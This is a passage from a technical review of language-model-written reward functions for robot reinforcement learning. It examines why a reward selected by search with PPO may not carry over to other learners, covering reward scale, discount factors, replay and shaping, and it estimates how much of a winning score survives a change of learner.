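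The paper uses both algorithms but only one learner per task, so it doesn't test whether the same reward works with either. The two ManiSkill2 learners also differ in their discount factor, which is 0.95 for SAC and 0.85 for PPO. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 36% of its value at 0.95 and about 4% at 0.85. A reward given mainly for finishing the task could therefore work with the SAC configuration but provide almost no learning signal at the starting position with the PPO configuration.

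The five questions above don't cover one other way a learner may have influenced the rewards in Text2Reward. In some experiments, GPT-4 was given an expert-written reward for a similar task as an example. With such an example, the reward it wrote for lifting a cube contains the term $1 - \tanh(5d)$, where $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the cube. ManiSkill2's rewards for lifting and picking up a cube contain the same term, including the coefficient of 5. Without an example, GPT-4 wrote a plain penalty proportional to the distance. If ManiSkill2's designers chose that coefficient by trial and error with a particular algorithm, the example carried part of their tuning into GPT-4's reward.

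### Rewards that depend on where training started

In Eureka's standard search, every policy starts from random weights, but in its best-known demonstration, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen starting from a pretrained policy. Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka had written for that purpose. They then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin, and the policy learned to spin the pen many times in a row. A policy trained on that sequence from random weights, with the same reward, did not complete a single turn. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the successful policy also had extra training. Still, whether the same reward worked depended on the starting policy, which for practical purposes is part of the learner.

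Some newer systems make this dependence part of the search. In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chang and colleagues describe ROSKA, which uses PPO on six of the Isaac Gym robot tasks. They argue that Eureka requires too much of a reward, because the reward has to guide a policy from its first random movements to the finished skill. They prefer a reward that only has to improve the robot's current policy.

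When ROSKA evaluates a new candidate, it therefore mixes the weights of the best earlier policy with random ones:

$$\theta_f = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0$$

Here $\theta_{\text{best}}$ denotes the weights of the best policy from the previous stage, $\theta_0$ denotes random weights, and $\alpha$ is the share of the old weights that the new policy inherits. Training continues from the old policy at $\alpha = 1$ and starts afresh at $\alpha = 0$. ROSKA mixes in random weights because a fully trained network can adapt poorly to a reward that differs from the one it trained on. For each candidate, it tries twelve values of $\alpha$ in short trials of 200 updates, uses a statistical model to pick the most promising value, and trains from that mixture. If no candidate in a batch beats the previous best, the language model writes more.

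Eureka trains all the candidates in a search with the same learner, apart from the seed. ROSKA gives each candidate its own value of $\alpha$, so two candidates in the same batch may start from quite different policies. A candidate's score then also depends on every reward that shaped the policy it inherited. If that policy already grips the object, a new reward can do well without any term for reaching or gripping, but the same reward might fail completely if training started from random weights with the same PPO settings.

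Huang and colleagues report that ROSKA reached an average score of 24.3 on a task in which a robotic hand turns an object, compared with 9.6 for Eureka, and 9.1 on the running humanoid, compared with 7.2. Across the six tasks, they report an average normalized improvement of 95.3% over Eureka, with 89% as much training data. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from better rewards, because ROSKA's final policy may include training from all five rounds, while each of Eureka's policies was trained for only one. The longer training could produce a higher score even if the last reward were no better than Eureka's.

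Tests with a fixed share of inheritance point to an important role for the starting policy:

| Share inherited | Ant | Humanoid | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.25 | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| 50% | 11.00 | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| 100% | 11.06 | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| Chosen for each candidate | 12.07 | 9.10 | 24.34 |

On the robotic hand, full inheritance more than doubled the score. On the humanoid, it gave a lower average than no inheritance, and the results varied widely between runs. The scores and spreads for 0% inheritance are identical to those reported for Eureka, so they probably come from the same runs. If so, the change from 0% to 50% also adds ROSKA's rule for writing extra candidates, which may account for part of the gain. A direct check would be to train a new policy from random weights with ROSKA's final reward. The scores above can't replace this check because they come from policies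 that carried over earlier training.

RDA also allows a warm start, so training can begin from the best checkpoint of the previous round. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed learning procedure in their formal problem statement, and they use SAC with a single network design throughout, for five rounds of four or eight candidates each. The warm start seems to matter much less here than in ROSKA. When Lee and colleagues added it to their version of Eureka on two difficult tasks, plugging in a charger and having a humanoid push a package, the average success rate rose from 50% to 55% over three seeds, which is too small a difference to be sure of with so few runs. RDA and ROSKA differ in algorithm, tasks and the way they reuse old policies, so we can't tell which of these explains the contrast.

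RDA's main innovation is its feedback. A vision-language model analyzes videos of each trained policy and scores it on a list of subtasks. RDA uses these scores, rather than the success rate, to choose which candidate to keep. When Lee and colleagues added video analysis to the warm-started Eureka, success on the same two tasks rose from 55% to 83%, and adding subtasks raised it to 100%.

Video gives the language model different information about the learner than reward statistics do, but that information still comes from one learner. In the package task, an early policy pushed the box with its torso although the instructions called for hands, so RDA multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by a contact measure that is zero unless both hands touch the box. This brings the reward closer to the instructions, and in that respect it should help any learner. It also makes early learning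 harder, because a robot gets nothing from that term for pushing the box until both hands are on it. This may be a minor problem for a warm-started policy that already reaches the box, but a learner that starts with random movements could take much longer to discover the reward.

In LaRes, another system that develops rewards and policies together, a reward's score can also depend on the other rewards in the search. LaRes evolves rewards alongside a group of off-policy agents, which reuse stored experience as SAC does. The agents share one store, called a replay buffer, so an agent training under one reward can learn from steps that others took under different rewards. If one reward makes its agent explore widely, the other agents may benefit, and a mediocre reward could score well because a better one had already led an agent to the goal. Someone who copies the winning reward code into a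 new project gets neither the shared data nor the other agents. Reports of such a reward should quote the score it earns when a single agent trains with it alone, from random weights and an empty buffer.

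## Why one reward can suit PPO and fail another learner

A reward can lose its advantage under a new learner for at least four reasons: the overall size of its values, the discount factor, how the learner explores and reuses data, and the length of training. The effects of size and discounting follow from the learners' formulas, so a few lines of arithmetic can show them in simple cases. The effects of exploration and training length depend on what happens during a run, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

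### Reward scale

Suppose a language model writes a reward for the button-press task, and a second version multiplies every term by 0.1. PPO's policy update is nearly the same for both because of a common implementation step, which Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, describe. Before each update, the program subtracts the mean advantage in the current batch and divides by the standard deviation:

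$$\hat{A}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\hat{A} - \operatorname{mean}(\hat{A})}{\operatorname{std}(\hat{A})}$$

If all rewards and value estimates shrink to a tenth, the advantages, their mean and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so normalizing the advantages cancels it.

With SAC at a fixed temperature, it doesn't cancel. Take a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, and let $p$ be the probability of the better one. SAC maximizes $p\Delta + \alpha \mathcal{H}(p)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

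$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\alpha}}$$

At a temperature of 0.2, a reward gap of 1 gives the better action a probability of 0.993, and a gap of 0.1 gives it 0.62. With the smaller gap, the best policy under SAC's objective takes the worse action 38% of the time, even if the learner estimates both rewards perfectly. In longer tasks, the same formula applies to the gap between the actions' long-run values, which include future entropy bonuses.

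A search that uses PPO therefore does little to separate the two versions, and the scale of the winning reward is close to arbitrary. That scale can determine whether the reward works with fixed-temperature SAC. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the paper that introduced the algorithm, found that when rewards were too small, a simulated four-legged robot's policy became nearly uniform and performed much worse. The paper names reward scale as the only setting that needed tuning in practice. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) found that three standard simulated robots all learned well when the reward was multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10. A simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, needed a factor roughly 100 times larger.

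Automatic temperature tuning largely repairs this. It treats entropy as a constraint and solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big] \ge \bar{\mathcal{H}}$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the target entropy. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 doesn't change which policy solves this problem. The temperature simply settles at a tenth of its former value, which in the two-action case means 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the better action keeps its probability of 0.993. Haarnoja and colleagues used the same settings for the benchmark robots and for Minitaur. The target entropy is still a setting that somebody has to choose, but much the same range of values worked on every robot they tried.

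Another repair is to rescale the rewards themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FLASHSAC*, do this in a version of SAC whose critic can represent returns only within a fixed range:

$$\bar{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\max\!\left(\sqrt{\sigma_{t,G}^2 + \epsilon},\; G_{t,\max}/G_{\max}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_{t,G}^2$ is the running variance of the discounted return, $G_{t,\max}$ is the largest return so far, $G_{\max}$ is the limit of the critic's range, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If all rewards grow tenfold, the denominator also grows about tenfold.

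PPO's protection has limits too, because its value network must still predict returns at their original size. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, trained PPO on 57 Atari games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 to 89 million. Researchers usually clip each Atari reward to a size of at most 1, and PPO did much worse without clipping. Compressing the value network's targets with a logarithm improved performance dramatically, which suggests that the problem lay in the value network. Clipping also evens out large and small rewards within a game, so the comparison does not test scale alone. Few robot rewards are likely to vary as much as Atari scores do.

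In more than four million training runs on five simulated robots, Adkins and colleagues found that normalizing advantages raised PPO's best performance but made it depend more on tuning other settings separately for each robot. They did not vary the reward's scale, so their result doesn't show how well normalization protects against a badly scaled reward.

None of these repairs changes the relative sizes of a reward's terms. In Eureka's running task, dividing the total reward by any number would have left the speed term just as dominant over posture.

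### Discount factor

The discount factor can change which behavior is best, so even a learner that optimizes perfectly may do the wrong thing. Suppose a reward pays 0.5 for every step that the gripper spends next to the button, and 10 once for pressing it, which ends the episode. Hovering forever is worth

$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

Hovering is worth 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The two behaviors are worth the same at $\gamma = 0.95$, so the arm should press the button at 0.9 and hover at 0.99. Stopping the episode after 500 steps hardly matters, since hovering is still worth 49.7 at 0.99. A search at 0.9 could select this reward without any sign of trouble, and a user who trained with it at 0.99 would get an arm that never presses the button.

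Text2Reward's two ManiSkill2 learners would also differ here. At PPO's discount factor of 0.85, hovering is worth only 3.3 and pressing is worth clearly more, while at SAC's 0.95 the two are worth the same. A designer who knows the largest discount factor anyone is likely to use can remove the conflict by making the final bonus larger than the value of hovering at that factor. In this example, the bonus would have to be more than 50 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

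Booth and colleagues measured large differences between discount factors in their gridworld. There is less evidence from robot tasks, and one apparent discount effect probably has another cause. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026), in *PPO vs. SAC*, trained a simulated space robot with two arms, each of which had to bring its gripper to a target at the right angle. The reward gave each arm points at every step for being close and well aligned, and added 300 points when both arms finished. They trained with each algorithm for four million steps on five seeds. SAC's policies succeeded in 78.6% of test episodes and PPO's in 7.4%. Yet PPO's policies earned the higher undiscounted return, 1,424 compared with 347, apparently by hovering a few centimeters from the targets and collecting the points for closeness.

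PPO's hovering doesn't seem to be explained by its discount factor, although the higher value (0.99, compared with 0.97 for SAC) could have made hovering more rewarding. When Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu retrained PPO at 0.97 with everything else the same, success was 4%, compared with 10% for the same seed at 0.99. The payments for closeness and alignment can't exceed 5 points a step for both arms together, so at 0.97 hovering forever is worth less than 170 points, well below the 300 for finishing. A better policy than hovering was therefore available at that discount factor, and PPO failed to find it. This control used only one seed, but it shows why a derived effect needs testing before it can explain a particular failure.

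### Exploration and stored experience

Both learners in the space-robot study often got close to the goal. About half of PPO's episodes brought both grippers within 5 cm of their targets. But both arms reached the required position and angle at some point in only 14.8% of PPO's episodes, compared with 79.8% of SAC's. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu think PPO had too few complete successes to learn from before it discarded them. SAC could replay each one many times, and its critic gradually passed the value of the 300-point bonus back to earlier steps.

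If that is right, the reward gave enough guidance over the last few centimeters for SAC but not for PPO. A search using PPO would probably have rejected this reward, even though SAC succeeded with it in almost four out of five episodes. Or the language model might have responded to PPO's training curves by adding terms for the final approach, which SAC didn't need. The choice of learner can therefore cause a search to discard good rewards as well as select bad ones.

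However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data reuse, because the two learners also differed in network size and in whether they normalized their inputs and rewards. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu also tuned each learner by hand, without giving both the same tuning effort. PPO's episodes reportedly averaged 569 steps, but if only success or the 1,000-step limit ends an episode, a policy that succeeds 7% of the time should average more than 900. This discrepancy makes the account of what happened in the failed episodes less certain than the success rates.

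Two sets of experiments on robot arms suggest that whether a learner with stored experience can do without guidance depends on how it uses that experience. Both used DDPG, an older relative of SAC that also learns from a replay buffer, with a technique called hindsight experience replay. If the arm was supposed to push a box to one place but pushed it to another, the program stores the attempt a second time with the actual destination as the goal. The second copy counts as a success, so the learner gets useful examples even if it never reaches the original target.

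In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), the reward was −1 at every step until the object reached its goal. With hindsight replay, DDPG learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly. With an ordinary replay buffer, it solved none of the three tasks. The researchers then replaced this sparse reward with several rewards based on the object's distance from the goal, and both versions of DDPG failed on all the tasks. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. A distance reward penalizes every push in the wrong direction, and an untrained policy makes many such pushes.

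Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, later tested sparse and dense rewards on four robot-arm tasks and a larger set of robotic-hand tasks, using five seeds each. This time DDPG with hindsight replay could learn from dense rewards, but it usually did better with sparse ones. Ordinary DDPG usually found dense rewards easier, although it learned little from either on many of the hand tasks. So changing only one component of the learner changed which reward worked better. The researchers suggest that dense rewards did worse with hindsight replay because the critic has to learn a complicated function of distances and angles instead of just separating success from failure. A dense reward also favors moving the object straight toward its goal, when it may be better to get a firm grip on it first.

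These experiments are good evidence that guidance can help one learner and hinder another, but neither paper tested PPO. They also show that a replay buffer alone doesn't replace guidance, since ordinary DDPG had one and failed on the sparse tasks. A PPO-tuned reward with many guiding terms is most likely to hinder a new learner that has another way to find successes, such as hindsight replay.

The buffer's size may also matter. Kim and colleagues store up to ten million steps instead of the usual one million because they expect a smaller buffer to overwrite rare but important experiences. If so, two SAC learners with buffers of different sizes could respond differently to a reward that depends on a few lucky successes.

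SAC's entropy bonus can also help when a reward encourages a bad habit. The Minitaur reward increased with distance covered, and the robot could easily cover some distance by diving forward and falling. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC with automatic temperature tuning escaped this habit in simulation by keeping its actions more varied. A learner that settles on one behavior sooner might need an extra penalty for falling, and a reward search that used such a learner would tend to select rewards with that penalty.

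### Training budget

A reward that produces fast early progress can give better results than another reward in a short training run but worse results in a long one. In a made-up example, reward A brings the arm to 60% success after one million steps and then levels off at 65%, while reward B reaches only 20% after one million steps but 95% after ten million. A search that trains each candidate for one million steps selects A, even if the team plans to train its final policy for ten million steps, where B is better.

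Fixed-temperature SAC has been tested with rewards that differ only in size. *Soft Actor-Critic* reports that large rewards made the robot learn quickly at first. A low temperature has the same effect as large rewards, and according to *Meta-SAC* (2020), it soon makes the policy almost deterministic, so the policy stops exploring and stays at a poor solution. A short search would therefore tend to favor the larger version of a reward, while a long search would tend to favor a more moderate one. Automatic temperature tuning should remove most of this effect, but it can't help when two rewards differ in their terms.

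More training doesn't always improve a low score. In the space-robot study, one longer PPO run leveled off at between 15% and 22% success by 16 million steps, and another reached only 1% after 50 million. PPO's low score with that reward was therefore not the result of stopping too early. A candidate's final score doesn't show whether more training would help, but its training curve sometimes does. If the score is still rising when training stops, that is a reason to extend the run before discarding the reward.

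It also matters whether the training budget is measured in steps or hours. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps to learn, but PPO, running many copies of the simulation in parallel, often reached a competitive level in less time. The study did not compare different rewards, so it is only indirect evidence here. But a team that replaces PPO with SAC and keeps the same number of hours may train for far fewer steps, changing the effective budget along with the algorithm.

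### What potential-based shaping guarantees

There is a way to add guidance that can't change which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for a method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher in more promising states. At each step from $s$ to $s'$, the program adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

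to the task's own reward. Over an episode, nearly all of these additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, or if the episode never ends and the potential stays bounded, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy can't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The argument also covers SAC at a fixed temperature, because the entropy bonuses are the same with and without $F$.

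In the button example, suppose the position next to the button has a potential of 20, and the starting position and the end of the episode have a potential of zero. Suppose also that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the arm reaches the button in one step. That step earns $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$. Each step of hovering then brings a penalty of 0.2, and the discounted penalties also add up to 19.8, so hovering forever earns a total of zero. Pressing the button on the second step earns 10 but loses the potential of 20, for a total of $19.8 - 0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$, which is what the press would have earned without shaping.

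The guarantee holds only if the reward code and the learner use the same discount factor. If the code still contains 0.99 but the learner uses 0.9, hovering is worth 18 and pressing 10.8, so the best policy is to hover. When a language model writes 0.99 into a shaping term, anyone who changes the learner's discount factor therefore has to change the code as well. Many generated rewards aren't potential-based, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. For example, the term $1 - \tanh(5d)$ that GPT-4 wrote in Text2Reward rewards the robot at every step for being near the cube. A designer could use the same expression as a potential instead.

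The theorem doesn't guarantee that every learner will learn equally fast, or at all within its training budget. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the true advantages don't change. Shaping can speed up learning only while the learner's estimates are still wrong, and its effect depends on how the learner makes and corrects them. Two potential-based rewards can therefore have the same best policy and still rank differently under PPO and SAC after a million steps.

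In the space-robot study, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu replaced the dense reward with a potential-based one to stop rewarding hovering. On a single seed, SAC's success rate fell from 84% to 54%, and PPO's fell from 10% to zero. The change did not help PPO finish the task, and it removed guidance that both learners had been using.

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) compared potential-based shaping with a looser alternative that gives up part of its guarantee. On simulated pushing tasks, the looser form worked better under DDPG, especially on the harder task, where its advantage was much greater. When the researchers repeated the experiments with PPO, the looser form had a very similar advantage, though PPO usually needed many more steps to learn the task consistently. Without shaping, PPO did better than DDPG, even though DDPG reuses stored data and PPO doesn't.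 The difference may come from PPO's randomized policy, which the researchers contrast with DDPG's deterministic one.

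## Estimating how much of a winning score will carry over

Booth and colleagues watched experts try about four rewards each, and many of the experts still overfitted. One Eureka search tries 80, so automation could make overfitting worse, depending on why the winning candidate scored highest. Its reward may be good in general, the reward may suit the learner used in the search, or the candidate's one training run may have been lucky.

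### Three parts of a score

Suppose that candidate $i$ receives the score

$$S_i = \mu + G_i + L_i + N_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all candidates. $G_i$ is the candidate's general quality, or how far above or below average it scores across the learners of interest. $L_i$ is its fit, or how many points it gains or loses with the search learner in particular. $N_i$ is the seed luck of a single training run. Retraining the same learner with a new seed changes only $N_i$, while switching to another learner changes both $L_i$ and $N_i$.

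A search observes only the sum, so it favors candidates in which all three parts happen to be high. If the parts are independent and follow normal distributions, each one accounts for a fraction of the winner's lead equal to its fraction of the variance. For general quality, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid S_i] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}\,(S_i - \mu)$$

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that general quality makes up 50% of the variance in scores, fit 30% and seed luck 20%, and that the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. By Chen and Tyler's (1999) approximation, the best of $n$ independent normal draws is on average $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. For 80 candidates this is about 2.4, so the winner leads the average candidate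 by about 24 points. About 12 of those points come from general quality, 7 from fit and 5 from luck. The winner would keep about 19 points of its lead after retraining with the same learner, and about 12 with a different one.

| Candidates | Winner's lead | Lead after retraining the same learner | Lead with a new learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 16 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| 80 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
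| 400 | 30 | 24 | 15 |

In this model, the winner loses half its lead with a new learner, whether the search tried four candidates or 400. Trying a hundred times as many candidates only triples the lead, and the number of points lost triples with it. The new learner still benefits from the larger search, because the winner's general quality rises from 5 points above average to 15. A large number of candidates is therefore a reason to discount the winning score, but not to search less.

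The winner can still be overfitted in Booth and colleagues' sense. Among 80 candidates, the one with the best general quality is about 17 points above average on that measure, compared with 12 for the winner. The search has therefore usually discarded at least one reward that would do better with a new learner.

### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, the new learner is unrelated to the old one. But much of the reward code's fit to the original learner probably carries over to PPO at a slightly different learning rate, so in the example with 80 candidates, the remaining lead would be between 12 and 19 points.

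Real task scores also have limits, so a normal distribution can describe them poorly. If the average candidate succeeds 85% of the time, the winner can beat that average by at most 15 percentage points. On a hard task, most candidates may score exactly zero.

Feedback causes a more serious problem. The model assumes that the search draws every candidate independently from the same pool, but Eureka's later candidates are revisions of an earlier winner. They keep the winner's general quality and its fit to the learner, but not its luck. The revisions may then add more general quality than fit, or the reverse.

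Suppose a first round of 16 candidates has the variance shares above. The winner scores about 18 points above the average candidate. About 14 of those points aren't luck, so 16 revisions of the winner start, on average, 14 points ahead. Suppose also that the language model works from PPO's training curves, so the revisions vary more in fit to PPO (a variance of 20) than in general quality (a variance of 10), while seed luck keeps its variance of 20. The best revision then scores about 27 points above the average first-round candidate. About 22 of these points would remain after retraining with PPO, but only about 11 would carry over to a new learner, which is 43% of the lead, compared with 50% for the first-round winner.

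Even here, the second round raises the new learner's expected lead from 9 points to 11. The round would lower that lead only if better fit came at the expense of general quality. That can happen if, for example, a distance term that helps PPO find the goal gets in the way of a learner with hindsight replay. The model treats fit and general quality as independent, which rules out such a trade-off, so we can't use it to estimate how common the trade-off is.

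*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives some evidence on seed luck in an adaptive search, though without a language model. Each reward consisted of twelve numbers that set how much an agent in a small gridworld gained from seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, or opening a door. Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One used CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates its sampling near candidates that have scored well, and the other drew rewards at random. Metoyer trained PPO under every candidate with three seeds on each of two tasks, then used ten new seeds per task for the three best candidates from each search. The score was the success rate averaged over all of training, from 0 to 1.

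| Search | Scores during the search | Scores on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all three random finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. In a final comparison with 20 more seeds, the tests found no clear difference between the two selected rewards on either training task. The drop in the CMA-ES scores is expected after selection on a few noisy runs, but the three-part model predicts a drop for the random finalists too, and Metoyer has no tested explanation for their rise. One possibility is that the new seeds differed in difficulty from the old ones. Candidates in the same batch also shared seeds, so a lucky set could raise every score in the batch, whereas the model treats each candidate's luck as separate.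 PPO was the only learner, so these changes can't be used to judge fit.

### From rank correlations to carry-over

In the three-part model, the share of the lead that carries over equals the correlation between single-run scores under the old and new learners, provided that both produce the same spread of scores. The illustration therefore assumes a correlation of 0.5. Booth and colleagues' gridworld results offer something to compare this with, but they are in the form of Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. For two normally distributed variables, a formula known as Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) sets out, links $\tau$ to the ordinary correlation $\rho$:

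$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

For PPO and A2C, $\tau = 0.25$ gives $\rho = 0.38$. A reward that scores one standard deviation above average under PPO should then score about 0.38 standard deviations above average under A2C. In the illustration, the winner's 24-point lead would shrink to about 9 points instead of 12.

The same conversion gives a rough estimate of where the best of 80 candidates would rank under a second learner. That candidate ranks at about the 99th percentile under the first learner, while a reward picked at random would rank at the 50th on average.

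| Search learner → new learner | $\tau$ | $\rho$ | Typical percentile under the new learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO → A2C | 0.25 | 0.38 | 82 |
| PPO → Q-learning | 0.13 | 0.20 | 69 |
| Q-learning, learning rate 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 66 |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 → 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 60 |
| PPO → DDQN | −0.04 | −0.06 | 44 |

These estimates assume normality, and Booth and colleagues chose a rank correlation because their scores did not look normal. However, *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) points out that stretching or compressing a scale without changing the order leaves $\tau$ the same. The conversion therefore requires only that some order-preserving rescaling would make the two sets of scores jointly normal. The resulting $\rho$ describes the rescaled scores and not the original points, so the percentiles are safer to use than a prediction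 such as "9 points".

A correlation over all rewards may not describe the best ones. In the gridworld, the same reward was best for both PPO and A2C, but converting their correlation into an expected percentile would have predicted that the best reward for one would fall to around the 82nd percentile for the other. The correlations are also uncertain. With 107 rewards, the true $\rho$ for PPO and A2C could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55.

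Noise also affects the estimates. Booth and colleagues averaged ten runs per reward, and less of the winner's lead should carry over when a search ranks candidates on single runs. If the candidates in the illustration had ten runs each, the correlation between learners would be about 0.61, or a $\tau$ of 0.42. None of the pairs in the gridworld came close to that $\tau$. The invented shares are therefore optimistic compared with the only large set of measurements, although a gridworld with four-number rewards may be a poor guide to robot tasks.

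### Does automation make the fault worse?

An automated search may lose more of its winner's lead than a person would when the learner changes, partly because it tries more rewards. In the illustration, a person who tries four rewards loses about 5 points of the lead, while a search over 80 loses about 12. A person may also change the algorithm between trials, so a reward gets some testing with other learners.

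The feedback is probably the stronger argument. The number of trials changes the size of the loss but not its share, whereas feedback about PPO's training can raise the share, as in the example of the two rounds. People also look at training curves, so the difference is one of degree, but Ma and colleagues build such feedback into every revision.

However, a language model tends to propose sensible rewards rather than random ones. If these resemble each other, there is less variation for selection to exploit, so choosing badly does less harm, but the scores are also less informative. Suppose that in the illustration the variances of general quality and fit both fall to a quarter, while seed luck stays the same. The best of 80 then leads by about 15 points, of which 8 survive retraining and 5 survive a change of learner. The lost fit is now worth 3 points instead of 7, but less than a third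 of the lead carries over, because luck makes up more of it.

The evidence that generated rewards are similar is incomplete. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's reference reward, using a distance called EPIC that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means two rewards have the same best policies. On Meta-World, rewards from Eureka, RDA and a third method averaged about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards for the Isaac Gym tasks had only a weak correlation with the human rewards, and a few had a negative one. The correlation tended to be weaker on harder tasks. The two studies used different tasks, measures and language models, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither compared all the candidates in a search with one another, and the argument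 depends on that comparison.

Two rewards separated by a small EPIC distance can also differ in how well they fit a given learner, because the shaping that EPIC ignores can still affect how quickly that learner improves. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the distance from the reference reward rose significantly in 10 of 40 combinations of method and task and fell in one. Further search may have adapted these rewards to PPO, or it may have found improvements on the reference reward that would help any learner.

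Searches are also fairly short. The published versions of the six methods that the BIRD team compared try 3 to 112 candidates per search, far fewer than the 5,196 rewards in Booth and colleagues' largest experiment. In the model, though, most of the loss already appears in searches of this length. A search over 16 candidates loses about 9 points, and one over 400 loses about 15.

The last argument for the milder view is that researchers train new policies under the final reward, as Ma and colleagues did with five more PPO runs. In the illustration, this would lower the reported lead from 24 points to about 19. But that lead would still include the 7 points that come from the reward's fit to the original learner, so someone using a different learner would get a lead of only 12 points.

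### What happens when the search changes shape

The BIRD team tested how much the arrangement of a search matters by running Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks with 80 candidates in total. At one extreme, the language model wrote all 80 in a single round, with no feedback. At the other, it wrote one per round for 80 rounds. The team also checked the first 16 candidates of each search to see what a smaller search would have found. Each candidate's score was the highest success rate at any checkpoint of one PPO run, and each search's score was that of its best candidate.

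With 16 candidates, the best score on seven of the ten tasks was about the same however the team divided the candidates into rounds. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, and more rounds of feedback helped.

With 80 candidates, the arrangement made even less difference on average. One round of 80 and ten rounds of 8 both beat five rounds of 16 by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Making the rounds smaller or larger over time changed the average by at most three points. On the three hardest tasks, the differences reached ten points, but only compared with five rounds of 16, which happened to be the weakest arrangement on those seeds.

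The results are flat partly because the tasks are easy. The BIRD paper reports that published methods already score near the maximum on six of the ten tasks. When several rewards reach almost 100% success, the winner barely beats the others, so selection can't overfit much. Later rounds also seem mostly to adjust coefficients, and if those adjustments barely change the score, choosing between them can't fit the reward much more closely to PPO. The tied rewards might still perform differently under SAC, but the search would choose among them more or less at random rather than systematically favor those that suit PPO.

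A flat result for the best of 16 means that a good reward usually turns up early, not that all 16 are alike. In the button-press round described earlier, success ranged from 0% to 89%. Metoyer suggests a similar explanation for why random search kept up with CMA-ES. If four yes-or-no features of a reward decide most of its quality, about one random reward in 16 will have all four right, and 120 draws will include seven or eight of these. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but it fits a case where many candidates share the features that matter and differ mainly in details.

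Harder tasks leave more room for overfitting. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single round of 32 on both of their benchmarks, which agrees with BIRD's results for the drawer, peg and pick-and-place tasks. As with the reward reflection experiment, PPO scores alone can't show how much of this gain is general quality and how much is fit to PPO.

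## What has been tried with generated rewards under a changed learner

In published work, researchers almost never train a new learner with a finished, unchanged reward to see whether it still works. Several studies retrain with the winning reward using new seeds, one trains with it for longer, and one changes the algorithm partway through the search.

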